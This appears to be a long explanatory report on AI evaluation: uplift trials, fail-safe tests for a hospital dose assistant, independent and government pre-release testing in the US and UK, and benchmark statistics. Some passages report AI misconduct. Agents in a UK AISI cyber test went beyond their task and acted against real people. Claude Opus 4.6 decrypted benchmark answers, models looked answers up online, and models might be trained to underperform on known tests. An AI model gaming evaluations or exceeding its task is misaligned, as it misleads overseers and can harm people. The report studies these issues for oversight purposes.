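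In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), UK AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards and warns that the results do not reflect performance in public use, where the safeguards are on. The test therefore shows less about what an ordinary customer could do. But switching the safeguards off was the right choice for measuring capability, because the results also cover somebody who defeats the safeguards or steals the model. To estimate the risk from the public version, testers would have to repeat the attack with the safeguards on and measure how often they stop it.

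The result is strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a reasonably well-secured network when nobody is defending it. UK AISI believes the result supports OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. Tests in this range have not yet measured how quickly a defended network would detect and stop such a model.

### How an uplift study works

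A simulation suits hacking because a model can carry out the whole attack through a computer. Making a biological virus requires a person to do physical work, so the danger depends on whether the model helps someone who could not otherwise do it. An uplift study measures that help.

Researchers divide volunteers at random into two groups and give both the same task. One group may use AI and the other may not. The result is a ratio:

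uplift = success rate with AI ÷ success rate without AI

A ratio of 1 means the AI made no difference, and 2 means it doubled the success rate. Readers also need the underlying rates, as they do with CAISI's ratio for hijacked agents. But even a rise from 1% to 2% could matter if a single success would be catastrophic.

*RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (2026), a study of randomized controlled trials that measure how AI affects people's performance, calls the term "human uplift" a misnomer. The term implies that AI improves performance, but some of the trials found that it did not.

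NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the first public draft of a US government guide, SP 2400-801, on 24 November 2026, with comments open until 22 February 2027. ("SI" stands for super intelligence.) Developers who cite the draft are citing text that may change.

An outside proposal is Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*. They borrow a framework from the social sciences with four kinds of validity and add a principle on transparency and repeatability. Each kind of validity rules out a different mistake:

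- **Statistical:** are there enough participants and successes to tell a real difference from chance?
- **Internal:** did the AI cause the difference, or did the groups differ in some other way?
- **Construct:** does the task represent the danger that the researchers care about?
- **External:** would the result hold for other people, models and places?

Under Measure 2.2 of the AI RMF, evaluations with human subjects must protect those subjects and represent the relevant population. The second requirement is hard to meet in studies of misuse, because the relevant population is would-be attackers and researchers have to use volunteers instead.

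For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies and found methodological problems at every stage. Practitioners are developing remedies, including shared task libraries, which would make studies easier to compare, and test infrastructure with recorded versions.

### The trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public uplift study in hands-on biology. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

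The five tasks together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave the participants goals but no protocols, and let them try as often as they liked. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The assessors did not know which group a participant was in.

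Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The uplift ratio was 0.79, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

The other results were a little more favourable to AI. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the data across tasks, the researchers estimated an uplift of about 1.4 for a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

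The chat logs help explain why the benefit was small. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but often gave them wrong sequences and materials when they had to choose DNA fragments and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI group's opinion of the models fell over the weeks.

The design handles internal validity well. The researchers registered their main measure beforehand and counted the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as failures. Excluding these people would have made the cell culture result significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%. But people may drop out because they are struggling, so excluding them can make the groups less comparable.

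Only nine people completed the core tasks, which makes the trial statistically weak. The range around the 0.79 estimate runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results don't rule out that AI more than doubled the success rate. By a rough calculation, if AI had doubled the rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the effect.

The trial also used models from mid-2025, which are now several generations old. Its participants were novices working alone, so the result may not hold for a trained biologist or for a group with money and a year to work. The trial is good evidence that those models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks, but it is poor evidence about the models of late 2026.

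Uplift studies will probably always be slow and labor-intensive. The trial's sessions took nearly 24,000 hours of participants' time if everyone attended, and the results appeared six months after it ended. A developer that releases a new model every few months cannot run a trial for each release, but it can use one to learn how well cheaper tests predict real help, then rely on those tests between trials. In this case the tests predicted badly, because the models already outperformed experts on biology question sets but gave novices little practical help.

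### Failing safely

The hospital's assistant will sometimes fail, however well the hospital tests it. A fail-safe test measures what happens when it does. The hospital has already tested the assistant on letters beyond its knowledge, which it should hand to a person. The hospital also has to test what happens when the equipment develops a fault or somebody switches the assistant off.

The team first decides what the safe result would be for each fault, then causes the fault on a copy of the system.

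| Event | Safe result | What testers count |
|---|---|---|
| The drug database stops responding | No draft, and the letter goes to a pharmacist | Drafts without a dose check |
| The connection drops while the assistant files an order | Exactly one order after recovery | Duplicate and missing orders |
| Staff stop the assistant halfway through replacing one drug with another | Both changes or neither | Patients left with both drugs or none |
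| The model starts to produce wrong doses | An alert and a shut-off | Minutes until each |
| The vendor's service is down all night | Staff write the orders themselves | Late orders |

Stopping an agent is not always safe. If an agent has cancelled a patient's old blood thinner but not yet ordered the new one, switching the agent off leaves the patient with neither. Testers should therefore stop the agent at many points in a task. They should also check that the off switch cuts off the agent's access to the pharmacy software, because a switch that only sends the model an instruction to stop may not work if the model itself has failed.

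The hospital can derive a limit for the response time from its risk tolerance. It handles 100,000 orders a year, or about 11.4 an hour. Suppose a fault makes one draft in five dangerous, and nurses miss one dangerous draft in ten:

dangerous doses per hour = 11.4 × 0.2 × 0.1 ≈ 0.23

A dangerous dose would then reach a patient about every four hours and 20 minutes. If the fault began at ten in the evening and nobody noticed until the pharmacists arrived at eight, 2.3 dangerous doses would be expected, almost a quarter of the year's tolerance. A limit of 30 minutes from the first wrong draft to shut-off would reduce that to about 0.1. Testers should measure the time to shut-off at night, with the usual number of staff and without telling them when the test will happen.

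Handing over takes time as well. A pharmacist who receives 30 unfinished orders at once needs to see which steps the assistant completed for each patient, or she may repeat some and skip others. Testers can measure how long she takes to clear the backlog and how many errors she makes. If the assistant has been drafting orders for a year, testers should also check that the nurses and junior doctors can still draft them without it.

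China's standard requires providers to have emergency measures for their models, and backups and recovery plans for data, models and tools. To check the emergency measures, an assessor reads the provider's documents and its records of past problems. This review can confirm that a plan exists, but a provider may discover only during a real failure that its backup doesn't load or that no one on duty has the password.

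The hospital might buy a second AI service as its fallback under Govern 6.2. If both services run on the same vendor's language model, one outage can disable both. At least one drill should therefore cut off the vendor completely.

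## Outside testers and government tests before release

The team that built the hospital's assistant knows it best but shares the assumptions that went into it. Under Measure 1.3 of the AI RMF, regular assessments therefore involve internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, independent assessors, or both. The organisation also consults users, specialists in the field and affected communities where its risk tolerance requires it.

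### What a second team adds

According to NIST, independent review can reduce internal bias and conflicts of interest. For example, a developer who has only seen letters with the dose on the last line will tend to write test letters that way. A project manager whose promotion depends on a spring launch has a reason to call a dangerous draft borderline.

A second team also lets the hospital estimate how many faults nobody has found. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching a sample twice. If one team finds *a* faults, the other finds *b*, and *m* faults are on both lists, then:

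total faults ≈ (*a* × *b*) ÷ *m*

Suppose the developers find 40 faults and the outside testers find 30. If 24 are on both lists, the total number of faults is about 50. The teams have found 46 of them, so about four remain. If only 10 are on both lists, the total is about 120, and about 60 remain.

The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that every fault is equally easy to find. In practice both teams find the obvious faults first, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Sharing test letters makes this worse, so the outsiders should write their own tests before they see the developers'.

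Outside testers may not be independent, since a testing company that hopes for next year's contract may soften its report. The hospital can reduce this pressure by fixing the fee in advance, having the testers report to the medical director instead of the project manager, and giving the board the unedited report. Measure 1.3 requires none of these steps, and a company can satisfy it using only its own staff.

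### Four kinds of tester

| Tester | Access | Who decides what to publish | What the tester may not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team outside the project | Potentially everything the organisation holds | The organisation | Suppliers' secrets, and mistakes that the whole organisation shares |
| Hired specialist | Whatever the contract allows, often only the finished system | Usually the client | Training data, earlier failed versions, the model's inner workings |
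| Embedded assessor | Staff, documents and internal systems, within an agreed scope | The assessor, subject to the company's redactions | Anything outside the scope |
| Government body | Whatever the developer agrees to, sometimes before release | The government, which may classify the results | Models that nobody submits, and each deployer's own setting |

A tester's access limits what they can conclude. Someone who can only send inputs and read outputs may not know whether the model refused a dangerous request or a filter blocked it, but could tell from the internal logs. A tester who can also read the company's records can look for test runs that the team never filed, which can't be found through the finished product alone.

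Giving testers more access also increases the risk to the developer, because a tester may leak trade secrets or, in the worst case, lose control of a copy of the model. According to NIST, the US testing centre has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software intended to let outsiders study data or models without either side revealing everything.

To test the dose assistant, the hospital would probably hire a security specialist and borrow a pharmacist from another hospital. No government body is likely to test the assistant itself, because governments concentrate on the underlying models and on dangers such as hacking and biological weapons. A government report on the vendor's model would therefore not cover doses.

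### Singapore's pilot with ordinary applications

In February 2025, Singapore's IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which matched 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist companies hired to test it. The organisers published their main report that May, and its four recommendations later informed IMDA's Starter Kit.

The first was to work out which risks matter in the particular application, since a general benchmark seldom covers them. The second was not to assume that suitable test data already exists, so the hospital's contract should name who prepares the letters and the agreed answers before the hired tester starts.

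The third is that testing only the final output may not be enough, and it is the most relevant to access. If the assistant drafts a wrong dose, it may have misread the letter or looked up the wrong drug, and a tester who sees only the draft can't tell which. So before signing, the hospital should promise the tester access to the intermediate steps. Finally, the organisers advised testers to be skilful and cautious when using language models as judges.

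The pilot is better evidence about how to organise such tests than about how safe applications are, because participation was voluntary and organisations that expected embarrassing results had little reason to join.

### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Some outside testers now work inside frontier AI developers. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

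OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays to publication.

Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison fits their daily access better than their legal position, because bank examiners have a legal right to be there, while METR's access depends on Anthropic's consent.

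The terms on publication matter as much as the access. A company can redact a detail, such as a working attack, without changing the report's conclusion, but delaying even a complete report may make it useless to a buyer who has to decide now, especially when developers release new models every few months. A strong agreement would set a maximum delay and let assessors state how much the company removed and why. It would also let them list what they asked to see and did not get.

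Both arrangements are too new for anyone to know how they will work under pressure, such as when an assessor wants to publish a finding that could delay or stop a launch.

### The American agreements of 2024 to 2026

US government testing began with voluntary agreements. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give NIST's testing centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after public release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover every frontier developer.

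More agreements followed until May 2026. Microsoft signed with both the American and the British testing bodies, and Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the work as covering national security and public safety risks. The centre also brought in a private tester, Scale AI. Scale AI's *first independent model evaluator for the USAISI* describes an arrangement in which developers could have Scale test a model once, using methods Scale had developed with the government, and could choose to share the results with AI safety institutes in several countries. One test for several governments would save a small developer a lot of work. But Scale also sells services to AI developers, so it needs the same safeguards as any other hired tester.

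The centre is currently responsible for leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, such as cyber, biological and chemical ones, and it works through voluntary agreements. Its one indirect source of leverage is an agreement to support evaluations for the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government. A developer that would refuse a test may reconsider if a purchase depends on it.

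### Executive Order 14409, step by step

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It moved the most sensitive tests of hacking ability to the intelligence and security agencies. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up the following process:

1. Officials build a classified benchmark of AI models' advanced cyber capabilities and decide which result makes a model a "covered frontier model".
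2. A developer that wishes to take part asks the government whether a model under development is covered. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" get it.
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who use the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.
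5. The developer releases the model. The order does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit.

The 30 days are counted back from the release to trusted partners, so the government may have the model for more than 30 days before the public does. Some tests fit easily within 30 days. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run through UK AISI's hardest cyber range took just over five hours. But the trial with 153 novices in a biology laboratory lasted eight weeks, so a comparable study would not fit.

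It would also be outside the order's scope, because the benchmark measures only cyber capability. A model that is mediocre at hacking could fail to count as covered even if it were very helpful to someone making a pathogen. NIST's centre can test for biological risks under its own agreements, but the order gives NIST only a consulting role in the new process.

The Congressional Research Service says the scheme could miss a danger if major developers decline to take part, officials define "covered" too narrowly, or the review is too short. It also warns that sensitive details about models would accumulate in government systems and attract attackers.

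### How voluntary is it?

The administration's conduct in the summer of 2026 makes it harder to believe that developers can refuse in practice at every step, as they formally can. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report from July, cites two people familiar with the matter who said that the administration had begun to decide which companies and organisations could use new frontier models. Developers had previously made that choice themselves. The administration had also asked OpenAI to restrict its release of GPT-5.6. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases.

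According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration went further with Anthropic, requiring it to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. After seeing this happen to a competitor, a developer may treat the next "voluntary" request as an instruction. Even if the order creates no licensing requirement, the developer can reasonably fear the consequences of refusing.

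### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework for steps 2 to 4 almost exactly on time. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reports that the White House went through it with companies at staff-level meetings in August and planned to show the details only to companies taking part in the process. Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner.

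Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. It sued in early September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government soon released 132 pages of records, but Marcus (2026) stressed in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the text only "very partly".

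Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework, the terms for companies joining a related clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, the names of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for these arrangements. The government refused on 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the refusal letter and its index, which list 30 records totalling 60 pages, all withheld in full. One is a seven-page document dated 31 July, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government cited exemptions for classified information, material protected by another statute, and privileged communications within government. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September.

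The White House declined to comment to Axios, so the case for secrecy has to come mostly from the order and the exemptions. That case is reasonable for the benchmark. A published list of cyber tasks would show foreign governments which abilities worry the NSA most. Developers could also train a model to stay just below a known threshold, or to do badly on the known tasks and well on others. Companies will also share more about unreleased products if they trust the government to keep the information secret.

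These arguments are much weaker for keeping the procedure secret. An examination board can keep its questions secret and still publish the rules, the length of the exam and the way to appeal. The order classifies only the benchmarking process. The government could presumably disclose how a developer applies, who qualifies as a trusted partner and what happens if the two sides disagree, without revealing any of the cyber tasks.

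Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* quotes Protect Democracy's complaint that a "secret de facto regulatory regime" governs frontier models. Because the rules are hidden, outsiders can't check whether officials treat competing companies alike or whether the process is really voluntary. A small developer that wasn't invited to the meetings can't prepare for the process. The seven pages may be harmless, in which case withholding all of them has reduced trust in the framework for little gain in security.

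### Britain's institute and its access

UK AISI also tests by agreement. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on goodwill. They still consider UK AISI highly effective and credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released. Its access sometimes extends beyond the models. In July 2026, UK AISI described how its staff attack the internal monitors that frontier companies use to watch their own AI.

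Testers have not always been able to rely on developers' goodwill. In 2024, a committee of MPs found that the new institute had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before release, according to Rowe in *MPs on AI*. The committee asked the next government to name any developers that had refused access they had agreed to give at a summit the previous November.

In 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly and share access, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. That November they published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had tested before its release. On 23 July 2026 they published another, finding that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed US models on cyber capability.

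ExploitBench, one of the tests for Kimi K3, measures whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a complete, working attack, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It therefore doesn't test whether the model can find vulnerabilities. The joint finding is also relative to the leading models, and a model that trails them can still do serious damage, particularly when they improve as fast as they did in 2026.

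Despite the partnership, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American officials had tested them. Both companies launched the models on 22 September 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) quotes a senior US official who told Politico that "they're American companies" and that the policy applied to every new frontier model. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the White House wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models.

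The administration had reversed the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph story carried by The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). British testers lost only a few weeks, but testers who have to wait until after a launch can no longer influence it.

Outside testing can itself cause harm. In August 2026, UK AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had gone well beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. AISI had given the agents internet access to imitate a real attacker's tools. It paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reported on 1 October that AISI could resume most of its evaluation work after tightening the agents' internet access, introducing live monitoring and reviewing the design of its tests.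 A developer that hands over an unreleased model should ask any tester, public or private, for the same precautions.

### Should the tests be compulsory?

On 6 December 2026 the British business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to have frontier models independently tested before release. His main argument was that Britain depends on models built abroad, and companies might respond to a British law by keeping their best models out of the country. He said that no single country could pass such a law alone, and that proposing rules with no one to regulate would be as bad as having all the companies and no rules (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*).

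EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026) reports that he also pointed to Britain's existing approach, in which each regulator oversees AI in its own sector. This is a fair answer for the hospital's assistant, since a health regulator knows more about doses than a general AI agency would. It is less convincing for the underlying language model, which people use in every sector.

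Officials also worry that UK AISI could lose its early access if a new regulator is created. A company may show a research partner weaknesses that it would hide from an official who could block a launch. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that the institute is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers, although the practices it develops with them could later feed into formal standards.

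A few days before Reynolds spoke, the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, had called for testing before release to become the norm. Most companies could in principle adopt this norm without a law. But a developer with something to hide can opt out of a voluntary scheme, so the models that most need outside testing may be the least likely to get it.

The House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee went further than Metreweli. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), came out on 18 November and lists ten gaps in the British system, including no statutory power to get access to models, no independent checks on companies' safety claims, and no power to halt a deployment. The committee also notes that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when a company's own safety assessment differs from the government's. A developer can therefore go ahead with a model even if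 UK AISI thinks it is too dangerous.

Both sides can cite the events of September as evidence. Those events showed that a tester without legal rights can lose its access overnight. But the request came from the White House, which a British statute would not have bound. Under such a law, OpenAI and Anthropic would have had to defy one of the two governments or postpone their British launches, the outcome Reynolds fears.

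Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, replies that Parliament can still set rules for AI sold in Britain. Countries do this with imported cars and medicines. Such rules would work less well for open-weight models, which his committee acknowledges are difficult to control once released.

The dispute depends largely on whether companies would give up the British market, and nobody has good evidence on that. The nearest comparison is the EU, where American developers still sell even though duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. But the EU is a much larger market, and the AI Act doesn't require them to give each model to a government tester before release. Reynolds' prediction is therefore plausible for a strict British law but doubtful for a light one, such as a duty to commission an independent test and publish a summary.

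An international agreement would remove the danger of acting alone. The committee wants Britain to seek a global convention on AI safety during its G20 presidency in 2027. The government's position has also been less fixed than Reynolds suggested. In September the AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

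The US Congress faces the same choice. The Congressional Research Service lists federal testing requirements among lawmakers' options, and one bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment.

A statutory duty would also need people who can carry it out. In *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) compare the policies of seven countries and the EU as of 15 August 2026, assessing legal force separately from clarity, resources and implementation. They write that the EU's rules have a clear legal basis but depend on unfinished technical standards and the capacity of many institutions. The US, by their account, has no comprehensive federal statute and relies on executive policy, existing agencies and the states. They add that a government with ample public computing power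 can support independent testing directly, and that countries need auditors and specialists in each field as well as AI researchers.

The comparison covers what governments have written down and deliberately leaves out how well it works. It still suggests a weakness in arguments that only call for testing to be compulsory. If Parliament made testing a legal duty but gave UK AISI no more staff or computers, the institute would have more models to test, and developers would wait longer for results or get shallower tests. For now, voluntary testing by UK AISI, which has skilled staff and early access to models, may find more faults than a regulator with full legal powers but no staff able to use them.

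## What a test result does and does not show

The board gets a report full of percentages no matter who tests the hospital's assistant. Each percentage comes from a limited number of letters or questions, so it depends partly on chance.

### The interval around a score

China's standard for chatbots requires at least 90% acceptable answers in a sample of 1,000. Suppose a chatbot gives 910. If *p* is the measured rate and *n* the number of questions, the usual 95% interval is:

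*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*) = 0.91 ± 1.96 × √(0.91 × 0.09 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.91 ± 0.018

That gives an interval from about 89.2% to 92.8%. If testers kept drawing new samples, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true rate. The chatbot has passed, but its true rate may be below 90%. It would need 918 acceptable answers for the whole interval to lie above 90%.

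A chatbot with a true rate of 89% ought to fail, but it has about a one-in-six chance of passing. If the provider tests three fresh samples and submits only the best result, its chance of passing rises to about 42%.

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Test writers sometimes enlarge a small set by rewording its questions. If the 1,000 questions are 200 questions in five wordings each, and the chatbot gets either all five wordings of each question right or all five wrong, the sample provides only as much information as 200 independent questions. The interval then widens to between 87% and 95%.

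### No failures

When a test finds no failures, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which is wrong. Testers can instead use the rule of three, which says that if *n* independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate could be as high as about 3 ÷ *n* at 95% confidence.

The rule approximates the calculation used for the hospital's 3,000 letters. It is less accurate for small samples, so the last two rows of the table use the full calculation.

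| Result | Trials | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous draft | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| No hidden instruction obeyed | 500 | 0.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra solved UK AISI's cyber range every time | 12 | 22% |
| No bad answer on harm to health in a Chinese test | 10 | 26% |

The hospital required the assistant to obey no hidden instructions, but even after a clean result on 500 letters, it could still obey up to about one in 170. That figure applies only to attacks like those in the sample.

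### One benchmark or all similar questions

In February 2026 NIST published AI 800-3, a report on the statistics of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* summarises it. The report distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse: benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider class of similar questions.

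In the Chinese test, the provider draws 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000. Because the sample covers half the bank, the interval narrows to between 89.7% and 92.3% if the tester only wants to know the score on that bank. Testing all 2,000 questions would remove the sampling error from that score. But users will ask questions outside the bank, and for those the tester still needs the wider interval.

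For generalized accuracy, NIST considers the simple formula valid, though evaluators can gain precision by running each question several times. For benchmark accuracy, the same formula makes the interval too wide. NIST also tried a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical method that is common in other fields but rare in AI testing. In its simplest form, it gives each AI model an ability and each question a difficulty:

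log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = ability − difficulty

Here *p* is the chance of a correct answer. An AI model with ability 2 answers questions of difficulty 0 correctly 88% of the time and questions of difficulty 2 correctly 50% of the time. The method estimates all the abilities and difficulties at once from the results.

NIST used three benchmarks to estimate the generalized accuracy of 22 frontier language models, meaning their accuracy on the wider class of questions each benchmark represents. The estimates were similar to simple averages but had narrower uncertainty intervals. Some pairs of models differed significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider class of questions, so a buyer who picks the model with the higher leaderboard score may not get one that is more accurate on that wider class.

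The method can also show where the uncertainty comes from. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of tasks, one about reading small tables and the other about judging whether arguments were valid. On the tables, the models were more consistent when answering the same question repeatedly, but their results varied more from one question to another. A tester would therefore learn more by adding new questions to the table tasks and by repeating existing questions in the argument tasks.

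On GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Similarly, the letters that the hospital's pharmacists find hard may not be the ones that the assistant misreads.

The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about the data, some of which testers can check. But if the test letters are tidier than the real ones, no formula can correct for the difference.

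### Does the test measure the right thing?

In Map 2.3 of the AI RMF, NIST asks organisations to document "construct validation", meaning evidence that a test measures what they say it measures. NIST gives more detailed advice in AI 800-2, a voluntary guide to automated benchmarks released as a draft on 30 January 2026. The guide is mainly for technical staff who run evaluations, but NIST expects people who read the results to benefit too.

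*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that NIST's draft recommends automated benchmarks for structured, stable tasks with answers that software can verify. These benchmarks are less suitable for subjective tasks or for work that people and AI do together. A benchmark could therefore test whether a hospital's AI assistant copies doses correctly, but not whether nurses catch its mistakes.

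The draft follows an evaluation from its purpose to its publication:

| Stage | What the evaluator does | What the hospital should look for |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | States what the test measures and how people will use the result | "Dose errors in letters about adult inpatients", not "medical ability" |
| Choice of benchmark | Documents whether the tasks measure this directly or only stand in for it | Whether the vendor used real letters or exam questions |
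| Running the test | Records the prompts, settings, tools and number of runs, and checks for bugs | The model version and whether it had internet access |
| Reporting | Gives the uncertainty, shares the details and limits the claims | An interval, results for each question and a list of untested uses |

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from the group that tested the reliability of AI agents, supports this structure but argues that the draft focuses too much on accuracy. The researchers want evaluators to report worst cases and the severity of failures, and to stop treating a single run as proof of reliability. They also want each claim to specify whether a person will check the output.

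### Leaked questions

A model may do well on a benchmark because its training data included the questions or because it found the answers during the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes both for a benchmark of hard web searches. Answers had leaked onto the public web through academic papers, blog posts and software discussions, where a model could come across them. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers.

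According to NIST's *AI models can cheat on evaluations?*, Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%.

One remedy is to keep the questions secret. In July 2026 NIST launched its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a platform where outside organisations supply unpublished data and developers submit models for testing on it. NIST (2026) plans to publish each model's scores with measures of uncertainty. Participation is voluntary.

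AITE began with three tests and results from one model. The tests cover quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices), genomic data and events in videos. NIST's *FAQs* caution that performance on these tasks may not carry over to new data. For now, the platform is more useful as an example of how to hold back data than as a source of results for buyers.

The hospital can do the same on a small scale by keeping its test letters away from the vendor. It can also check for leaks by testing the assistant on new letters of the same kind and difficulty. If the assistant gets 98% of the old letters right but only 91% of the new ones, the old ones have probably leaked, provided that both sets are large enough to rule out chance.

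### Errors by AI judges

Many evaluators use a language model to grade answers because people are too slow. The judge's mistakes can turn a failure into a pass. Suppose 12% of a chatbot's answers are bad, and the judge flags 75% of the bad answers and, by mistake, 1% of the good ones:

measured bad rate = (0.12 × 0.75) + (0.88 × 0.01) ≈ 0.099

The report would show 90.1% acceptable answers, just above the Chinese threshold, when the true figure is 88%. Grading more answers with the same judge would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

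A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct the result:

true bad rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate) = (0.0988 − 0.01) ÷ (0.75 − 0.01) = 0.12

To find those error rates, people also have to grade a representative sample, as *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises. This guide for outside evaluators builds on AI 800-2 and comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. The sample has to contain enough bad answers to give a precise detection rate. If it contains 40 and the judge catches 30, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 62% to 88%.

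Answer keys can also be wrong, as they were in the customer service tasks that the Princeton researchers removed. Without those tasks, almost every agent also scored better at predicting its own success, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when an incorrect key counts its answer as wrong.

### Weak prompting

A low score may mean that the test did not bring out the model's full ability. The instructions may have been unclear, or the tester may have given the model too little time to reason. In a test of dangerous abilities, such a mistake makes the model look safer than it is, and a developer eager to launch has little reason to look for it.

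The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to vary prompts and settings and to record what they tried. It also warns that a provider may serve a degraded version of a model, such as one compressed to save computing power. Evaluators can check for this by comparing early results with the developer's published scores.

Too much adjustment causes the opposite error, because a prompt can come to fit the specific test questions. The Network suggests experimenting on a handful of items, using 70% to 80% for tuning, and keeping 20% to 30% for the final score. It calls failing to separate the tuning and scoring questions one of the most common and consequential mistakes. However, a score based on fewer questions is less precise. If only 250 of 1,000 questions are left for the final score, a result of 91% has an interval from about 87.5% to 94.5%.

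### Cheating

An AI agent can sometimes use its tools to get a high score without doing the task. If the hospital kept the pharmacists' correct orders in a folder that its agent could open, the agent might copy them.

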